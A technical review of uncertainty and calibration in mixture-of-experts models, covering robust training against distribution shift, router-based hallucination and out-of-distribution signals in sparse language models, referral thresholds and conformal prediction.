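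If nothing shifts, every a(s) is 1, and the gap is zero whenever the errors m(s) − p cancel on average. The gap is zero under every such shift if and only if every error is zero. If all the errors are zero, so is their sum. Conversely, suppose some configurations have true rates above their outputs. New data made up only of these configurations would have a positive gap, so calibration would fail. The same argument works for true rates below the outputs.

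The output has to be correct for every combination of weights and expert probabilities, which is a much stronger requirement than the one for hard routing. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Temperature scaling can't either, because with two classes it makes the same adjustment to every combination that produces the same output.

A mixture of calibrated experts isn't necessarily calibrated. With soft routing, Wong and colleagues call an expert calibrated if its errors average to zero at each of its output values, weighting each input by the expert's gate weight. Adding these conditions across experts and output values shows only that the mixture's average output matches the overall label frequency.

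The derivation used for Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem also works with these input-dependent weights, so if the mixture is calibrated, experts that disagree while sharing weight can't all be calibrated. Although Wong and colleagues don't mention it, the conditions therefore imply that a soft mixture that loses its calibration through a shift must have had at least one miscalibrated expert beforehand, or experts that never disagreed while sharing weight. The proposition still holds, because its proof doesn't rely on the experts being calibrated.

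### Training for unfavourable mixes

Nobody can predict which configurations will become more common, and measuring the label frequency of each one would take far too much data. Wong and colleagues therefore use the loss as a stand-in. For one training example, the loss is the negative log-likelihood, L = −ln p, where p is the probability the mixture assigns to the correct class.

Their first method, Robust MoE, gives more weight to examples with high losses. In each batch of training examples, example i gets the weight

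q_i = exp(ηL_i) / Σ_j exp(ηL_j)

and training minimises the weighted sum Σ_i q_i L_i. The experiments use η = 2, which makes each weight proportional to 1/p². An example whose correct class gets a probability of 0.1 therefore counts 81 times as much as one whose correct class gets 0.9. Of all the ways to raise the batch's average loss to the same level, this one stays closest to equal weights, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the first 40 per cent of the passes through the data, training uses equal weights, because early losses mostly reflect the random starting parameters.

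The method guarantees that the average loss on new data can exceed the robust training loss, calculated over the full training distribution, by at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the training distribution, divided by η. Because the loss combines calibration error with refinement error, this guarantee limits miscalibration only indirectly.

Robust MoE also gives high weight to mislabelled and truly ambiguous examples. The second method, Robust Filtered, is meant to avoid this by keeping the ordinary average loss and adding a reweighted loss for selected examples only. An example is selected if the mixture's loss is higher than the best expert's, or if the experts disagree enough that the gate-weighted variance between them, summed over the classes, is above 0.01.

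The filter may be weak, because its first condition probably admits most examples except those that the experts already predict almost perfectly. A weighted average is below its highest value unless all the experts with nonzero weight agree, so the mixture nearly always has a higher loss than the best expert. Wong and colleagues require a difference of only 0.000001. Any advantage of Robust Filtered may then come mainly from keeping the ordinary loss, but the experiments don't separate the effect of keeping that loss from the effect of the filter.

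### Results on images and comments

Each mixture in the experiments has four experts, which are single linear layers on top of a shared network. A small gate with soft routing weights the experts' class probabilities. Wong and colleagues trained each model five times and tested it on three kinds of shift.

In CIFAR-10H, where many people labelled each image, the "hard" images are the 327 out of 10,000 on which no label reached 70 per cent of the votes. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and each test uses a style that was missing from training. CivilComments contains online comments that a classifier has to mark as toxic or not. Its hard subset consists of comments that mention a demographic group. Toxicity classifiers often flag such comments even when they are harmless.

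| Method | CIFAR-10H accuracy, all | CIFAR-10H ECE, all | CIFAR-10H ECE, hard | PACS ECE, sketches | CivilComments ECE, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.2% | 0.054 | 0.276 | 0.217 | 0.105 |
| Plain mixture | 92.0% | 0.055 | 0.281 | 0.183 | 0.108 |
| Mixture, each expert calibrated | 92.0% | 0.049 | 0.262 | 0.190 | 0.101 |
| Robust MoE | 90.4% | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
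| Robust Filtered | 91.0% | 0.013 | 0.122 | 0.065 | 0.040 |

Calibrating each expert with its own temperature helped only slightly on the hard CIFAR-10H images and comments. On the sketches, it raised ECE from 0.183 to 0.190, and temperature-scaling the mixture's output instead raised it to 0.189. Both increases are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the safest conclusion is that neither method helped. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar failure on satellite images, where a temperature fitted to clear images left ECE almost unchanged under heavy cloud (0.400 before scaling, 0.403 after).

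Both robust methods greatly reduced ECE on the shifted data. They lost no accuracy on CivilComments, and on PACS sketches they were about as accurate as the plain mixture. On PACS paintings, however, accuracy fell from 76.7 per cent with the plain mixture to 73.2 per cent with Robust Filtered and 69.2 per cent with Robust MoE.

Robust MoE also had a worse ECE than the plain mixture on the full CIFAR-10H test set because it was underconfident. Its average confidence was 0.80, but its accuracy was 90 per cent. On the hard images, its average confidence of 0.63 nearly matched its accuracy of 61 per cent, while the plain mixture had an average confidence of 0.91 and an accuracy of 64 per cent.

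The low ECE on hard images therefore comes partly from lower confidence everywhere. Temperature scaling reduced Robust MoE's overall ECE from 0.090 to 0.036 but raised its ECE on the hard images from 0.074 to 0.115. Even so, Robust MoE does more than lower all confidences equally, since 0.115 is still less than half the plain mixture's ECE after temperature scaling (0.262). Robust Filtered is the better choice for a system that will process mostly ordinary images, because it had the lowest overall ECE and lost less accuracy.

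### Did the gate cause the miscalibration?

Wong and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that routing makes soft mixtures fragile. The experiments show that calibrating the experts separately isn't enough to calibrate the mixture, but they provide much less evidence about the cause.

The single network has no gate, yet it was about as badly calibrated as the plain mixture on the hard images and comments. Overconfidence on difficult inputs could explain both results. Wong and colleagues could have tested this explanation by applying the robust loss to the single network, but they didn't include that comparison. They did test frequency-aware gradient rectification, an existing method that removes the part of a training update that would worsen calibration. It wasn't designed for mixtures, but it reduced the plain mixture's ECE on the hard comments from 0.108 to 0.065.

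The four experts may also have disagreed very little. Scaling each expert before combining them gave nearly the same ECE as scaling the mixture afterwards, with a difference of at most 0.001 in every test. Roschewitz and colleagues found that the order did matter for ensembles of separately trained models, but it matters less when the members' outputs are nearly identical. Separate temperatures can also change the mixture's label when experts favour different classes, yet accuracy stayed the same to three decimal places throughout. If the experts rarely disagreed, conflicts between them can't account for much of the miscalibration.

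The shifts in these experiments also break the theory's assumption that each configuration keeps its label frequency. Selecting images that people find ambiguous or moving from photographs to sketches probably lowers the mixture's accuracy within each configuration. This makes the tests more realistic, but a rise in ECE no longer shows that errors had been cancelling.

The calibration baselines also look weak. On the full CIFAR-10H test set, temperature scaling reduced the plain mixture's ECE only from 0.055 to 0.049, even though the temperature was fitted on images of the same kind. Guo and colleagues obtained a far larger reduction on similar small images. The fitting procedure may have stopped before it found the best temperature. If so, a better fit would narrow the gap to the robust methods.

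### What disagreement adds to a stated probability

Wong and colleagues argue that calibration is most fragile where several experts have substantial weight and give different predictions. This is a reason to look at disagreement apart from predicting errors. If one expert has nearly all the weight, the mixture behaves much as it would under hard routing. If the experts agree, the weights hardly affect the output. For two experts that predict 0.65 and 0.55, moving a tenth of the total weight from one to the other changes the output by 0.01. If they predict 0.9 and 0.1, the same shift changes it by 0.08.

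High disagreement is then a reason to distrust the stated probability, which could be too high or too low, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the label is wrong. This argument is plausible, but it isn't part of the proposition, and experts can also agree on a wrong probability. In the example with an output of 0.6, the output is off by 0.2 whether the experts agree or disagree.

Gate-weighted mutual information and gate-weighted variance suit this purpose better than expert variance, which can be high even when the gate gives one of the experts almost no weight.

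A disagreement score can also help correct the probability. In the same example, the gate-weighted variance is zero for the first configuration and 0.09 for the second. Fitting the pavement rate separately for low and high variance gives 0.8 and 0.4. These rates remain correct when the proportions change to 20 and 80 per cent, whereas a rate fitted to the output alone would still be 0.6, which is now wrong. Real mixtures have far more configurations, so fitting to both the output and the variance would remove only some of the hidden differences.

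No such correction can separate inputs with the same configuration, such as the dark city pavement and the motorway service area in the earlier table. If service areas become more common, the label frequency within that configuration changes, and the proposition doesn't cover this.

We still lack direct evidence that disagreement marks badly calibrated predictions. Pavlitska and colleagues didn't report whether their mixture's calibration errors on corrupted A2D2 images were concentrated where the experts disagreed. Wong and colleagues selected difficult test data by human agreement, image style or subject matter. They acknowledge that these subsets and a high loss are only proxies for fragile configurations, and suggest using the gate's weights and the experts' disagreement instead. That would require estimating the true label frequency for similar configurations. They also caution that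 ECE can miss a small group of inputs whose errors cancel against others in the same bin.

Wong and colleagues chose small mixtures to keep other influences out of the experiments. They expect the problem to persist in large sparse mixtures, and perhaps to get worse, because more experts allow more configurations, but they haven't tested this. Their formula applies only to experts that output probabilities, which excludes the experts in a layer-level mixture.

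## Signals from the sparse mixtures inside language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it outputs a probability distribution over its vocabulary. In *Variational Routing*, Li and Wicker (2026) found that all 18 openly available models in the top 50 of the LMArena leaderboard were layer-level mixtures. The routers and experts in these mixtures compute many intermediate values for every token. Researchers have begun to test whether these values can show when a model is writing something false or answering an unfamiliar kind of question.

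### Why the four scores do not carry over

Predictive entropy can still be computed from the next-token distribution, but this is true of any language model, with or without experts. Mutual information and expert variance need class probabilities from each expert, whereas the experts inside a transformer output hidden vectors. The layer adds these vectors together and training optimizes only the result, so two experts can contribute different but compatible information rather than competing answers. Large differences between their outputs may be normal.

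Most experts produce no output for a given token. OLMoE, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, has 16 layers of 64 experts and runs 8 experts in each layer per token. The 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 has 30 layers and selects 8 of 128 experts in each, plus one that always runs.

Gate entropy is the easiest signal to carry over, but there is now a router in every layer. An OLMoE answer of 40 tokens has 640 router entropies, which have to be combined somehow. The layers may not be equally informative. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) analysed routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, on hard maths problems. On tokens that the paper classes as fragile, the shortfall in routing quality grew from 11.4 in the first layer to 20.4 in the last. A mistake in the last layer directly affects the next-token distribution, because no later router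 can correct it. A plain average over all layers could therefore dilute the most useful values.

### Three substitutes

*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) defines substitutes based on the router's weights, the active experts' outputs and how experts are used over a text. In each layer, the router scores all N experts and applies the softmax function to the scores to get the weights g_1 to g_N. The k experts with the largest weights then run.

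**Router entropy** is gate entropy computed over all N experts before any are selected, so its maximum in OLMoE is ln 64, or 4.16 nats. A high value means that the router spreads probability over many experts, which is supposed to indicate that the model has little information about the input.

**Expert similarity** compares the directions of the active experts' output vectors. If S is the set of selected experts and e_i is the output of expert i,

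Sim = Σ_{i∈S} Σ_{j∈S} g_i g_j cos(e_i, e_j)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A low similarity is supposed to indicate disagreement, but it can also occur because the weights of the selected experts usually add up to less than one. Suppose two selected experts produce identical outputs. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5 the similarity is 1, but with weights of 0.3 and 0.2 it is only 0.25, because the other half of the weight belongs to experts that did not run.

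Saliencro, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure*, avoid this by first rescaling the selected experts' weights so that they add up to one. With w_i for the rescaled weights and ē = Σ_i w_i e_i for the combined output, their disagreement score is

D = Σ_i w_i ‖e_i − ē‖² / Σ_i w_i ‖e_i‖²

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. D is zero when all outputs are identical. For outputs of equal length, it equals one minus the similarity computed with the rescaled weights.

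**The spread of expert use** describes a whole text instead of one token. For each layer, add up the weight that every expert has received in the tokens where the router selected it, and divide by the total. This gives each expert a share u_i. Two summaries of the shares are

Gini impurity = 1 − Σ_i u_i²

effective number of experts = 1 / Σ_i u_i²

If a model uses eight experts equally on a text, the Gini impurity is 0.875 and the effective number is 8. Both measures tend to rise with the length of the text, regardless of its content. The effective number cannot exceed 8 after one token of an OLMoE answer, but it can reach 64 after eight tokens.

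### Detecting false statements in OLMoE and Gemma 4

Fonseca and colleagues tested these signals on hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. OLMoE and Gemma 4 answered questions about current events from RealTime QA, a platform that publishes such questions with supporting passages. Each model answered every question twice, with and without the passage in the prompt. Questions from January 2024 to December 2025 supplied 4,636 training answers per model. The test used 365 questions from the first half of 2026 and 200 from each of four other collections.

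Another language model, GLM-5.1, compared each answer with the reference passage or answer and marked the unsupported parts. Every token that overlapped a marked part counted as hallucinated. One person checked 200 of the training answers without seeing these labels and agreed with GLM-5.1 on 86.5 per cent of the answers. GLM-5.1 had flagged 20 answers that the person accepted and passed 7 that the person rejected.

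The labels measure whether the passage supports an answer, so a correct answer can still count as hallucinated. For a question about who had won a film festival's director award, the passage mentioned only the director of "Barbie". Gemma 4 correctly answered "Greta Gerwig", but GLM-5.1 labelled the answer hallucinated, presumably because the passage did not name her.

The table gives the AUROC of single signals, averaged over the five test sets.

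| Signal | OLMoE, answers | Gemma 4, answers | OLMoE, tokens | Gemma 4, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router entropy | 0.565 | 0.327 | 0.574 | 0.446 |
| Expert similarity | 0.397 | 0.717 | 0.442 | 0.437 |
| Gini impurity of expert use | 0.599 | 0.824 | 0.561 | 0.626 |
| Effective number of experts | 0.685 | 0.784 | 0.675 | 0.602 |
| Entropy of the next-token distribution | 0.381 | 0.604 | 0.639 | 0.541 |

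Hallucinated answers from Gemma 4 usually had lower router entropy than supported ones (AUROC 0.327), the opposite of what the theory predicts. Treating low entropy as the sign of hallucination would raise the AUROC to 0.673 on Gemma 4 but lower it from 0.565 to 0.435 on OLMoE. Whether high or low entropy indicates hallucination therefore depends on the model, and finding out requires labelled answers.

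Expert similarity is harder to interpret because the paper does not state whether a high or a low value counted as a warning of hallucination. Under either reading, the results for the two models are opposite. If a high value was the warning, hallucinated answers had less similar expert outputs on OLMoE, as expected, but more similar ones on Gemma 4. If a low value was the warning, they had more similar outputs on OLMoE and less similar ones on Gemma 4.

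The way of combining layers and tokens also matters. Within one layer, Gini impurity and the effective number of experts always rank texts identically, because both rise when Σ_i u_i² falls. Yet their token-level AUROCs on OLMoE are 0.561 and 0.675. Since AUROC depends only on the ranking, the gap must come from how the values were combined across layers. The answer-level figures are also somewhat inflated, because they use the way of combining tokens that worked best for each signal.

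Expert use may do well on Gemma 4 partly because of answer length. In the examples Fonseca and colleagues give, Gemma 4 often answers in a few words when it has the passage ("19%", "Luke Humphries") and in full sentences when it does not. Longer answers use more experts, and answers without the passage are mostly the hallucinated ones. This would explain why Gini impurity reaches 0.824 for whole answers but only 0.626 for tokens. The paper includes no baseline that uses length alone.

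### Combining the signals

Since no single signal was reliable, Fonseca and colleagues trained classifiers on all of them, along with ordinary signals from the hidden vectors and the attention mechanism, which passes information between tokens. The input was 1,360 numbers per token for OLMoE and 4,470 for Gemma 4. The classifier scores each token, and the answer's score is the highest of its token scores. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, performed best on average of the five types of classifier.

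The table compares it with some of the baselines at the whole-answer level. LLM-Check computes a score from the hidden vectors, and HaluNet is a trained network that uses hidden vectors and output probabilities. SelfCheckGPT and Semantic Energy generate five more answers and compare them. Times are relative to plain generation.

| Method | AUROC, OLMoE | AUROC, Gemma 4 | Time, OLMoE | Time, Gemma 4 |
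|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Check, hidden vectors | 0.817 | 0.722 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| HaluNet | 0.851 | 0.901 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | 0.784 | 0.707 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Semantic Energy | 0.866 | 0.475 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Combined classifier | 0.882 | 0.912 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The combined classifier had the highest average on both models, but it beat HaluNet by only 0.03 and 0.01 and took more than twice as long. Most of the extra time goes into extracting the signals. Standard software returns only the weighted sum of the experts' outputs, so the researchers had to replace part of the model's code to save each output separately, which doesn't change the model's answers. Router entropy alone should take far less time to extract, since the router computes its weights anyway.

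Fonseca and colleagues don't report results for the same classifier trained on the ordinary signals alone, so it is unclear how much the experts and routers contribute.

A bigger problem is that the labels closely match whether the prompt contained the passage. In Gemma 4's training data, 1,980 of the 2,289 hallucinated answers came from prompts without the passage, and 2,009 of the 2,347 supported answers came from prompts with it. A detector that used only the presence of a passage would have an AUROC of 0.86 on these data. The same calculation for OLMoE gives 0.80, because only 6 of its 2,318 answers without a passage were supported. The test sets also mix both kinds of prompt in nearly equal numbers. A good part of the classifier's 0.912 and 0.882 could therefore come from detecting whether the prompt contained a passage. Separate AUROCs for answers with and without a passage would show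 how well the classifier performs without this cue, but the paper doesn't give them.

The OLMoE averages are also shaky because, in two of the five test sets, only 19 of 400 answers were supported, so the AUROC there depends on how the classifier happened to score those 19.

Although the classifier ranked well, a threshold chosen on the training questions worked poorly on four of the five collections. The F1 score is high only if a detector catches most hallucinated tokens and raises few false alarms. With that threshold, XGBoost had a token-level F1 of 0.782 for Gemma 4 on the new RealTime QA questions, but between 0.116 and 0.175 on the other four collections.

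### The argument from epistemic uncertainty

In an appendix, Fonseca and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect routing to reveal hallucinations. They start from the Bayesian interpretation of mutual information, applied to the next token and the model's parameters. A confident answer is suspect if the mutual information is high relative to the average entropy. However, calculating the mutual information requires a posterior over the parameters, which a trained language model doesn't have.

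The researchers concede this in the appendix and use routing signals as empirical stand-ins, because Pavlitska and colleagues found that expert disagreement captured epistemic uncertainty in road scenes. This argument by analogy does not connect a router's entropy, or the angle between two hidden vectors, to the mutual information it starts from. The road-scene experts were whole models whose class probabilities could contradict each other, and gate entropy in that study barely differed between familiar and unfamiliar scenes. Even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would miss falsehoods that a model learned from its training data and repeats with confidence, as the researchers note.

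### Learning a distribution over router scores

All the signals so far leave the model's predictions unchanged. Li and Wicker's method can change them, because it adds a small network to the router that estimates how uncertain the router's scores are, and lets this uncertainty influence which experts run.

Their motivation is that ordinary routers are brittle. They added random noise to the token vectors in Granite, an IBM model with 3.3 billion parameters, and checked which experts the router selected with and without the noise. At a noise level of 0.005, the noise in each of a vector's 1,536 coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.005 times the average vector length, which adds up to about a fifth of the vector's length. At that level, the overlap between the two selections was 0.65 with the ordinary router and 0.886 with variational routing, where 1 means identical.

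In the main version of the method, the added network turns the router's fixed scores into a normal distribution. For a token with hidden vector h, the scores are

s = s₀(h) + Δ(h) + L(h)ε

Here s₀ contains the original scores, Δ is a learned correction, and ε is a list of independent standard normal numbers. The learned matrix L determines how much each score varies and which scores vary together. Their covariance matrix is Σ = LLᵀ. Training minimises the loss on the task plus a small multiple of the penalty

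½ (tr Σ + ‖Δ‖² − N − ln det Σ)

where tr Σ is the sum of the scores' variances. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a distribution centred on the original scores, with a variance of 1 for each score and no correlation. The penalty is zero if the network changes nothing from that starting point. Reducing one score's variance to 0.25 costs 0.32, so training does it only where more definite routing improves the answers enough.

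To process a token, the model draws 35 sets of scores, applies the softmax to each, averages the resulting weights and runs the k experts with the highest averages. The experts run only once per token, so the method adds about 1 per cent to Granite's computation. The uncertainty signal is tr Σ. A high value should mean that the training data gave little reason to prefer particular experts, but the value may not be high for an input unlike the training data, because the network is then extrapolating.

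Li and Wicker fine-tuned each model on multiple-choice questions. They then froze the model and trained only the networks added to the ten layers where routing was most sensitive to noise. For the detection test, they trained the models on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. They then tested how well the signals separated these questions from two other sets of science questions and from medical and legal exam questions.

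| Model | Total parameters | AUROC, ordinary router entropy | AUROC, variance of learned scores | ECE, ordinary router | ECE, variational router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 3.3 billion | 0.652 | 0.749 | 0.252 | 0.015 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 14.3 billion | 0.677 | 0.773 | 0.127 | 0.014 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 16.4 billion | 0.637 | 0.733 | 0.168 | 0.054 |

The AUROCs are averages over the four foreign sets, and the ECEs are for OpenBookQA. Detection improved consistently across models, but mostly on distant subjects. On Granite, the AUROC rose from 0.679 to 0.844 for medical questions and from 0.683 to 0.834 for legal ones, but stayed at 0.61 for the easier of the two science sets.

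Li and Wicker attribute the better detection to modelling correlations between experts. However, tr Σ sums only the variances, so correlations can affect it only through training. A simpler version that treats the scores as independent reached 0.737 on Granite, compared with 0.749 for the full version.

The fall in ECE is large, but no baseline applies temperature scaling to the model's final output, which would be the simplest remedy. One baseline uses a fixed temperature inside the router and selects experts at random. Applying dropout in the router, another simple change, already reduced Granite's ECE to 0.037.

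Accuracy also dropped noticeably in some tests. Granite's accuracy on OpenBookQA fell only from 74.6 to 74.0 per cent, but when the researchers trained and tested Granite on medical questions, it fell from 55.0 to 49.4 per cent. Qwen1.5-MoE lost about as much accuracy on the medical questions.

Their second method learns a temperature for each token and draws the experts at random from the rescaled weights. The entropy of those weights had an average AUROC of 0.743 on Granite, almost as good as the learned variance, although the temperature alone was at chance level (0.509). This result is less secure because it differs from the one in Li (2025), *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, a master's thesis that preceded the paper. The corresponding entropy scored 0.683 on medical questions in the thesis but 0.834 in the paper. The paper doesn't explain the change, and both works describe this method's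 training as unstable.

Another option is to model uncertainty in the experts instead of the router. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* applies a Laplace approximation to the second linear layer of each expert after fine-tuning. This improved both ECE and negative log-likelihood for Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE on common-sense questions. Router uncertainty represents doubt about which experts to use, while expert uncertainty represents doubt about what the experts have learned. Li and Wicker consider the two approaches complementary but think modeling uncertainty in the experts takes much more computation.

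Variational routing requires fine-tuning and access to the model's weights. The evidence for it comes only from multiple-choice questions, where the model outputs a single letter, and from models of up to about 16 billion parameters. Li and Wicker leave longer generated text and models of 70 billion parameters or more to future work. They tuned the settings only on Granite, which may be why ECE improved less on DeepSeek-MoE.

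### What an unmodified router tells you

High entropy in an unmodified router can mean that the input is unfamiliar or that several experts would handle it equally well. Developers often add a training penalty for uneven use of the experts, so the routing weights partly reflect the need to use all of them.

Any router signal should also be compared with the entropy of the model's output, which can be computed without access to the model's internals. Li made this comparison on Granite. With the ordinary router, output entropy separated medical from school science questions with an AUROC of 0.762, compared with 0.679 for router entropy. With the variational router, the AUROC was 0.853 for output entropy and 0.844 for the learned variance. Variational routing therefore helped, but a user could get the benefit from the output alone. Li and Wicker conclude that their variance is better than "standard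 predictive entropy", although their detection experiments compare it only with router-level signals.

In the hallucination results, output entropy also did better than router entropy at the token level on both OLMoE and Gemma 4. For whole OLMoE answers, router entropy had the higher AUROC, but at 0.565 it was close to chance.

Saliencro and colleagues report a small advantage for internal signals. They added mixtures of small trainable modules to two frozen language models and tested how well different signals detected harder or more ambiguous questions. Output confidence reached an AUROC of 0.640, router entropy 0.651, and a blend of router entropy and expert disagreement 0.668. The blend did not improve ECE. The modules are much smaller than the experts in a full mixture-of-experts model, and a gain of 0.03 is too small to outweigh the other comparisons.

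Tests on larger models are still rare. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) studied models made by merging the weights of several others, and tested whether changes in routing reveal where the merged model goes wrong. It examined about 2,000 routing events in the last five layers of each of two merged Qwen3-30B-A3B models. Every confidence interval for AUROC included 0.5, which is chance level. The paper shows that unusual routing can be harmless, but it doesn't rule out a useful signal in an ordinary model of this size, because it measures how far routing has moved from that of a source model, not router entropy.

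Output entropy is therefore the better starting point for a team with an unmodified sparse model. Router entropy takes little compute to record as well, but the team would need labelled examples of that model's own answers to learn whether it adds anything and whether high or low values signal a likely error. The correct and incorrect answers should come from the same kinds of prompts.

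## Setting thresholds and keeping them valid in use

Once a team has fitted a score to observed errors, each prediction comes with a probability of being wrong. The team still has to decide when to use the mixture's answer, when to give no answer and when to pass the case to a person. In a self-driving car there is no time to consult a person, so abstaining might mean slowing down until the next images are clearer.

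### From costs to a threshold

Let q be the probability of error, C_e the cost of an error and C_r the cost of a referral. Using the answer costs q · C_e on average, so if the person is always right, referral is cheaper when

q > C_r / C_e

If an error costs 20 units and a referral costs 1, the threshold is an error rate of 5 per cent. In the earlier example of 1,000 predictions, the three score bands had error rates of 1, 12 and 88 per cent, so the team should refer the top two bands. If an error costs 5 units and a referral still costs 1, the threshold rises to 20 per cent and only the top band is worth referring.

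| Predictions referred | Errors let through | Total cost, error = 20 | Total cost, error = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 1,400 | 350 |
| Highest 50 | 26 | 570 | 180 |
| Highest 200 | 8 | 360 | 240 |
| All | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If reviewers get a share h of the referred cases wrong, the referral threshold rises to C_r/C_e + h. When h is 10 per cent and an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the threshold is 15 per cent, and the middle band is no longer worth referring. The team should measure h on the cases the system actually refers, since inputs that confuse the experts may confuse people too. For abstention, the threshold is the cost of giving no answer divided by the cost of an error.

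Suppose the data change but the team keeps referring the same two bands. In fog, more predictions get high scores, so the three bands contain 600, 250 and 150 predictions, but each band's error rate stays the same. In the earlier city with dark asphalt pavements, only the lowest band's error rate changes, rising from 1 to 5 per cent.

| Data | Referred | Errors let through | Error rate of the answers used | Total cost, error = 20 |
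|---|---|---|---|---|
| As calibrated | 200 | 8 | 1% | 360 |
| Fog | 400 | 6 | 1% | 520 |
| Dark asphalt | 200 | 40 | 5% | 1,000 |

In fog, the reviewers have twice as much work, but slightly fewer errors get through. If they can handle only 200 cases and the team raises the threshold to stay within that limit, 200 predictions from the middle band go unreviewed, and the errors that get through rise from 6 to 30. On dark asphalt, the referral rate stays the same, but the extra errors make the system cost as much as referring everything.

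### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a tolerated miss rate, α, and outputs a set of labels that should contain the right one with probability at least 1 − α. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) gives a common recipe for classifiers. Each held-out calibration example is scored as one minus the probability the model assigned to its true label. With l examples, the threshold is the ⌈(l + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

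With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.6, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.4. The mixture's output of (0.69, 0.31) then gives the set {pavement}. An output of (0.55, 0.45) gives both labels, so the system can refer the pixel.

The guarantee holds for any model if the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90.

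Coverage of 90 per cent is an average, which can combine 99 per cent on motorways with 72 per cent in cities if two thirds of the images show motorways and the rest show cities. Coverage can also be higher than the accuracy of the single-label answers that the system uses. With two classes, a set containing both labels always contains the correct one, so all the misses fall on the single-label sets. If a fifth of the sets contain both labels and 10 per cent of all sets miss, the error rate among the single-label sets is 12.5 per cent.

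### Calibrating on cases with similar gate weights

Comparing each new input mainly with calibration cases of the same kind can reduce the difference between motorways and cities. Kong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Mixture-of-Experts Gating Similarity*, use the gate to find these cases. Their method, MoE-CP, works on mixtures that predict a number and outputs an interval around the prediction. Papernotes' unofficial summary of the paper describes the procedure and gives rounded results.

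The method first saves the absolute error and the gate weights for every calibration case. For a new input, it draws an expert at random τ times, with the gate's weights as the probabilities, and records the share of draws that each expert received. If r is this list of shares and w(x_i) is the list of gate weights for calibration case i, the case counts with weight

a_i = exp(−τ · KL(r ‖ w(x_i)))

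where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The new input gets a weight from the same formula, and its unknown error counts as infinite. After rescaling the weights to add up to one, the method goes up the sorted errors until their weights reach 1 − α, and the error at that point is the distance from the prediction to each end of the interval.

Suppose τ is 100 and the draws split 80 to 20 between the two experts. A calibration case with gate weights of (0.8, 0.2) then gets a calibration weight of 1, one with (0.7, 0.3) gets 0.076, and one with (0.5, 0.5) gets almost 0. The interval therefore depends almost entirely on cases with nearly the same gate weights. If there are so few of these that the calibration weights add up to less than nine times the new input's own weight, a 90 per cent interval becomes infinitely wide, which at least makes the shortage obvious.

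The coverage guarantee depends on the random draws. The weight a_i is proportional to the probability that case i's gate weights would have produced the same draws. If the data are exchangeable, the rescaled weights are therefore the probabilities that each case, old or new, was the one whose gate weights produced the draws. Coverage is then at least 1 − α for each possible result of the draws, and so also on average.

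According to Papernotes, coverage was close to the 90 per cent target on simulated data from three domains and on two real datasets (bike rentals and temperatures), and the intervals were shorter than those of the competing methods. On the bike data, coverage was about 90 per cent even in the worst slice, the region of inputs where it was lowest. Varying τ between 50 and 300 made little difference. The mixtures had only two or three experts. When data was limited, using fewer experts gave shorter intervals because that left more comparable cases.

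Wong, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Coverage in Combined Prediction Sets with Weighted p-values*, instead calibrate each expert separately. For each candidate label, an expert gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration cases that fit its predictions worse than this label does. The method averages the p-values using the gate's weights and includes the label in the prediction set if the average exceeds α. Suppose the label "road" has a p-value of 0.02 for the city expert and 0.5 for the highway expert. At α = 0.1, gate weights of (0.95, 0.05) give an average of 0.044, which excludes "road", while weights of (0.7, 0.3) give 0.164, which includes it. Because the weights depend on the input, the method also multiplies the average by a correction factor learned from additional held-out data.

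On four regression datasets, ordinary conformal prediction came closest to the target coverage overall but fell short in the worst slice. The weighted method met or nearly met the target there, but its intervals were wider. Its formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With 200 cases for learning the correction and a 5 per cent chance allowed for an unlucky sample in that step, a 90 per cent target guarantees only about 75 per cent coverage.

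### Recalibration under real shift

Both methods still assume exchangeable data, so neither protects against the dark asphalt. The gate would probably treat those scenes as ordinary city streets, and MoE-CP would calibrate them on data from such streets, where errors are small. In *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction*, the drug-binding mixture kept its coverage near the target on unfamiliar molecules, but that is an experimental result that the theory doesn't guarantee.

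Some versions of conformal prediction correct for a known shift by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new data. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this works well for low-dimensional inputs but is fundamentally limited for inputs such as prompts. The same limitation applies to images. For time series, Aviv and colleagues keep replacing the calibration set with the most recent cases, which partly offsets the drift. Their method requires the correct answers soon after the predictions, and these are available the next day for a weather forecast but may never be available for a car's camera.

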